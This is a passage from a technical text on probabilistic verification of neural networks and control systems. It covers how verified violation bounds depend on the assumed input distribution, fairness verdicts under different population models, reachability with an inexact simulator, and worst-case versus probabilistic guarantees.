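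The usual remedy is to make the lasting part of the disturbance a state variable, so that only its changes count as noise. In a method based on cells, each such variable adds a dimension. The forward method has an option that needs less computation, which Liu and colleagues use for their drone. They treat the wind as an unknown input within fixed limits, handle it in the worst-case part of the calculation, and use the probabilistic margin only for the rapid fluctuations.

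## How much a result depends on the assumed input distribution

A guaranteed bound on the violation probability p holds only for the input distribution used to calculate it. The constant wind in the previous section raised a failure probability from 0.001 to 0.85, even though the proof was correct. But if we know how far the real distribution can differ from the assumed one, we can still use the old bound to limit the violation probability under the real distribution.

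### Carrying a bound to another distribution

If the new input density is nowhere more than M times the assumed one, every event becomes at most M times as likely, because its probability is the integral of the density. With M = 20, a proof of p ≤ 10⁻⁶ becomes a proof of p ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁵. This works well for rare violations, but M is often infinite. For Gaussian inputs, moving the mean or raising the standard deviation makes the ratio of the densities grow without limit in the tails. Lowering the standard deviation keeps M finite, but the maximum ratios for independent inputs multiply. For 784 inputs with standard deviations 1% below the assumed value, M is 0.99⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 2,600.

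The other rule, which always applies, is that p changes by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, because that distance limits the change in the probability of any event.

The second rule is weak when there are many inputs. Suppose that 784 independent Gaussian inputs have variance 1, and the mean of each is 0.1 standard deviations higher than assumed. The true and assumed distributions differ only along the direction of the shift, where their means are 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 standard deviations apart. They differ most on the event that the input lies closer to the new mean, which has probability Φ(1.4) = 0.919 under the new distribution and 0.081 under the old one. The distance is therefore 0.84, compared with 0.04 for a single input with the same shift.

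After a proof of p ≤ 10⁻⁶, the rule would therefore still allow a violation probability of 0.84. That is too pessimistic, because the event behind this number was never rare. For a Gaussian whose mean moves by d standard deviations, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics gives a sharper limit. An event with old probability p has a new probability of at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d).

For p = 10⁻⁶, this is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ with one shifted input and 0.025 with 784. A shift that is hard to notice in any single pixel can make a violation 25,000 times as likely.

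Recomputing the bound is usually better than transferring it. Whether a box is safe or violating depends on the network and not on the input distribution, so the boxes found by branch and bound keep their labels and only their masses change. In the running example, f = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), branch and bound needed only a few splits to prove the half with x₁ ≤ 0 safe and the strip with x₁ > 1/2 violating. Suppose x₁ now has density (1 + x₁)/2 on [−1, 1] instead of being uniform, so that large values are more likely. M is 2, and the total variation distance is 0.25. The true violation probability rises from 0.3125 to 0.521.

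| Method | Bounds on the new p |
|---|---|
| Density ratio | 0 to 0.625 |
| Total variation distance | 0.063 to 0.563 |
| New masses for the old boxes | 0.438 to 0.750 |

All three are valid, so together they put p between 0.438 and 0.563. The box-splitting algorithm PV normally keeps only the running totals, so it would have to store its boxes to allow this.

### Fairness verdicts under different population models

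In fairness verification, the input distribution is a model of the population, and changing it can reverse the verdict. Albarghouthi and colleagues tested 13 programs that predict whether a person has a high income, using three population models fitted to the same dataset. A program met the fairness requirement if its rate of high-income predictions for women exceeded 0.85 times its rate for men. The first population model treats all variables as independent. "Bayes Net 1" adds correlations between them, and "Bayes Net 2" also requires that a person's years of education not exceed their age.

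Under the independent model, a person's other characteristics carry no information about sex, so a program that ignores sex is automatically fair. FairSquare found six programs to be fair under this model but unfair under Bayes Net 1, although the paper gives conflicting results for one of them. Several of the six are decision trees that never use sex as an input.

The neural networks in this benchmark passed the fairness check under all three input models, which use unbounded normal distributions. When Boetius and colleagues cut these distributions off at realistic limits, two of the three networks remained fair. The table shows the verdicts for the third, which has three inputs and two hidden neurons. In the last column, the same requirement applies only to people who count as qualified.

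| Population model | Range of inputs | All people | Qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | unlimited | fair | fair |
| Independent | realistic | fair | fair |
| Bayes Net 1 | unlimited | fair | fair |
| Bayes Net 1 | realistic | unfair | unfair |
| Bayes Net 2 | unlimited | fair | fair |
| Bayes Net 2 | realistic | unfair | undecided after 15 minutes |

Both verdicts are correct, each for its own distribution. A likely cause of the change is capital gain, an input that only this network uses. If 90% of people have no capital gain, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts at least 37% of its mass below zero, so cutting off that part changes the distribution a great deal. The truncated distribution is still a poor model of a variable that is usually exactly zero, so the new verdict may not hold for the actual population either.

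*Fairness as a Program Property* suggests that a government agency could publish a population model, such as one based on census data, against which every organisation would have to verify its programs. This would make verdicts comparable and let outsiders criticise the model. The model's details would then matter, since cutting off impossible values was enough to change a verdict here.

### The shape of the noise

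Even two distributions with the same mean and covariance can give different results. In *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, Kishida (2025) tested a small digit classifier with 64 inputs on random images from six distributions, all meant to have the mean and covariance of real images of the digit 6. The margin in the table is the score for 6 minus the highest score for any other digit.

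| Distribution | Misclassified | Standard deviation of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0% | 1.1 |
| Normal | 0.0% | 1.9 |
| Lognormal | 1.4% | 2.4 |
| Weibull | 1.5% | 2.3 |
| Power law | 2.7% | 2.8 |
| Student's t | 5.7% | 4.3 |

Student's t has heavier tails than the normal distribution, so it produces more extreme images. An engineer who assumed normal noise would have seen no errors, but the heavier-tailed noise causes the network to misclassify one in 18 images. The margin's standard deviation varies almost fourfold, which is surprising for inputs with equal covariance, so part of the difference may come from how the samples were generated.

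Kishida's method gives a guarantee for every distribution with the stated mean and covariance, but the bound is loose. The method extends the semidefinite method of Fazlyab and colleagues to bound the average over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 20%. If this average is on the safe side for every such distribution, p is at most 0.2 for all of them. Kishida proves that when the inputs have mean zero and the input region is an ellipsoid shaped by the covariance, the method gives the same region as Fazlyab and colleagues' original method. With 64 inputs and a level of 20%, that ellipsoid extends 18 standard deviations in every direction.

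### Reachability when the simulator is wrong

For control systems, the assumed distribution often comes from a simulator. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) use a method similar to NNV's conformal mode. They train a network to imitate simulated trajectories, compute the network's reachable set, and enlarge this set by a high quantile of the network's errors on fresh simulations. If the simulator is accurate, the 95% quantile (with a small correction for sample size) gives a set that contains a new trajectory with probability 95%.

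Choosing a higher quantile allows for an inaccurate simulator. If the permitted failure probability is 5% and the real and simulated distributions are at most 0.02 apart in total variation, the 97% quantile is enough. If they may be 0.05 apart, even the 100% quantile gives no guarantee, because the shift alone could account for the full 5%. The method also works with other measures of distance, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

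The user must supply the distance, which can be large over a whole trajectory. If a single noise variable is off by a tenth of a standard deviation at each of 100 steps, the total variation distance is 0.38. But the proof requires only the distance between the distributions of the errors, which can be much smaller because each trajectory has just one error value. Measuring this distance requires real trajectories, and with enough of them one could measure the errors directly and would not need the correction. The method is therefore most useful when real data are scarce and there is some other reason to believe that the simulator is within a known distance of the real system.

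*PCA-DDReach* (2025) also treats the gap between simulated and real trajectories as a distribution shift. It assumes that both start from the same distribution of initial states, so a shift in that distribution would need separate treatment.

### Worst-case or probabilistic requirements

The main argument for worst-case bounds is that a probabilistic bound depends on the input distribution. An attacker searches for an input that causes a failure instead of drawing one at random, which amounts to replacing the input distribution with a single point. The density ratio is then infinite and the total variation distance is 1, so no positive bound on p limits the attacker's success. Limiting it requires a proof that covers every input the attacker can reach.

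The second argument concerns inputs such as photographs or text, whose distribution has no usable formula. Most experiments on image classifiers avoid the problem by adding artificial noise to a known image. The resulting bound covers noisy copies of that image, and says little about the next photograph the network will receive. A generative model could provide a distribution over images, but the bound would then apply to the generated images. The example with 784 inputs shows how far apart two distributions can be even if they look alike pixel by pixel. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues likewise warn that a single precise model can create false confidence when the inputs' distributions, or the dependence between them, are only partly known. (P-boxes and imprecise copulas are their remedy.)

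Those who favour probabilistic bounds can reply that a worst-case set is an assumption too. Real attackers need not limit themselves to changing each pixel by at most 0.03. They might rotate the image or put a sticker on the object, and a proof for small pixel changes covers neither. A set small enough for a proof to succeed may exclude inputs that will occur. Enlarging it to include everything physically possible would make most networks fail somewhere in it, and the result wouldn't show how often. Mangal and colleagues argue that a single violating input doesn't refute a probabilistic property, and that the unknown input distribution can be approximated from data.

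Sensor noise is the best case for this approach. An engineer can point a distance sensor at a fixed target, record thousands of readings, and fit a distribution to the errors. Thermal noise is not adversarial. It may also have no strict upper limit, in which case a worst-case proof over a bounded set still needs a probability to account for noise outside that set.

Measurements support only moderate claims about how rare large errors are, though. If none of 10,000 readings has an error above some limit, we can conclude with 95% confidence that such errors have a probability below 0.0003. A bound of p ≤ 10⁻⁹ would require extrapolating the fitted distribution far beyond the data, and the results for Student's t show how much the tails can matter.

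Systems that face attackers, such as spam filters and face recognition, need worst-case guarantees because an attacker can choose inputs that would otherwise be improbable. This reason is weak for a sensor in a sealed machine, where the network may fail a worst-case test because of an input that will never occur. Many systems receive both adversarial and ordinary inputs, which is a reason to combine worst-case and probabilistic requirements.

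### Worst case over some inputs, probability over others

Let X be the random inputs and let u be the inputs that an attacker can choose from a set U. There are two ways to combine them:

- the largest value of P(f(X, u) < 0) over all u in U;
- P(f(X, u) < 0 for at least one u in U).

The attacker must choose u before seeing X in the first probability but sees X first in the second, so the second is at least as large. For example, if X is a fair coin toss, the attacker names heads or tails, and a violation occurs when the two match, then the first probability is 1/2 and the second is 1. Which one is appropriate depends on what the attacker can observe.

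In the running example, let x₁ be drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], and let an attacker choose x₂ from the same interval. With x₂ = 1, every positive x₁ leads to a violation, and no choice of x₂ causes one if x₁ ≤ 0. Both quantities are therefore 1/2. When x₂ was also random, the violation probability was 5/16. A purely worst-case analysis would show only that violations exist.

Branch and bound can handle the second quantity with a small change. A box of random inputs counts as safe only if the output bounds are nonnegative for every u in U. It counts as violating if a single u makes the output negative throughout the box. Only the random inputs contribute to the box's mass. Probabilistic robustness of Bayesian neural networks has the same form, with random weights and worst-case inputs.

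A mixed guarantee can also protect against errors in the distribution. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, estimate reachable sets from sampled trajectories of general dynamical systems. They bound the probability that a random trajectory can leave the set after a worst-case perturbation of size up to R. If this probability is at most ε, then for every distribution within Wasserstein distance μ of the original one, the probability of leaving the set is at most

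ε + μ/R.

The term μ/R comes from Markov's inequality, as in the earlier bounds based on the Wasserstein distance, and the worst-case part of the guarantee covers every trajectory that moves by at most R. (The bound ε comes from samples, so the result holds with a chosen confidence.)

The added term, μ/R, can be large. In the test of shifted distributions, μ is 0.0243, so μ/R would be 0.81 with R = 0.03, the value used in the other experiment. A larger R lowers this term but requires a larger reachable set.

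The rule works much better if no input moves further than the perturbation allows. Suppose each of the 784 inputs shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, and we can prove that, with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁶, no further change of up to that size per input causes a violation. The shift is one such change, so p ≤ 10⁻⁶ still holds after it, even though the total variation distance is 0.84. However, the proof needs a larger safety margin. For a linear function with weights of equal size, the value at the mean must be 7.6 standard deviations above the threshold instead of 4.8.
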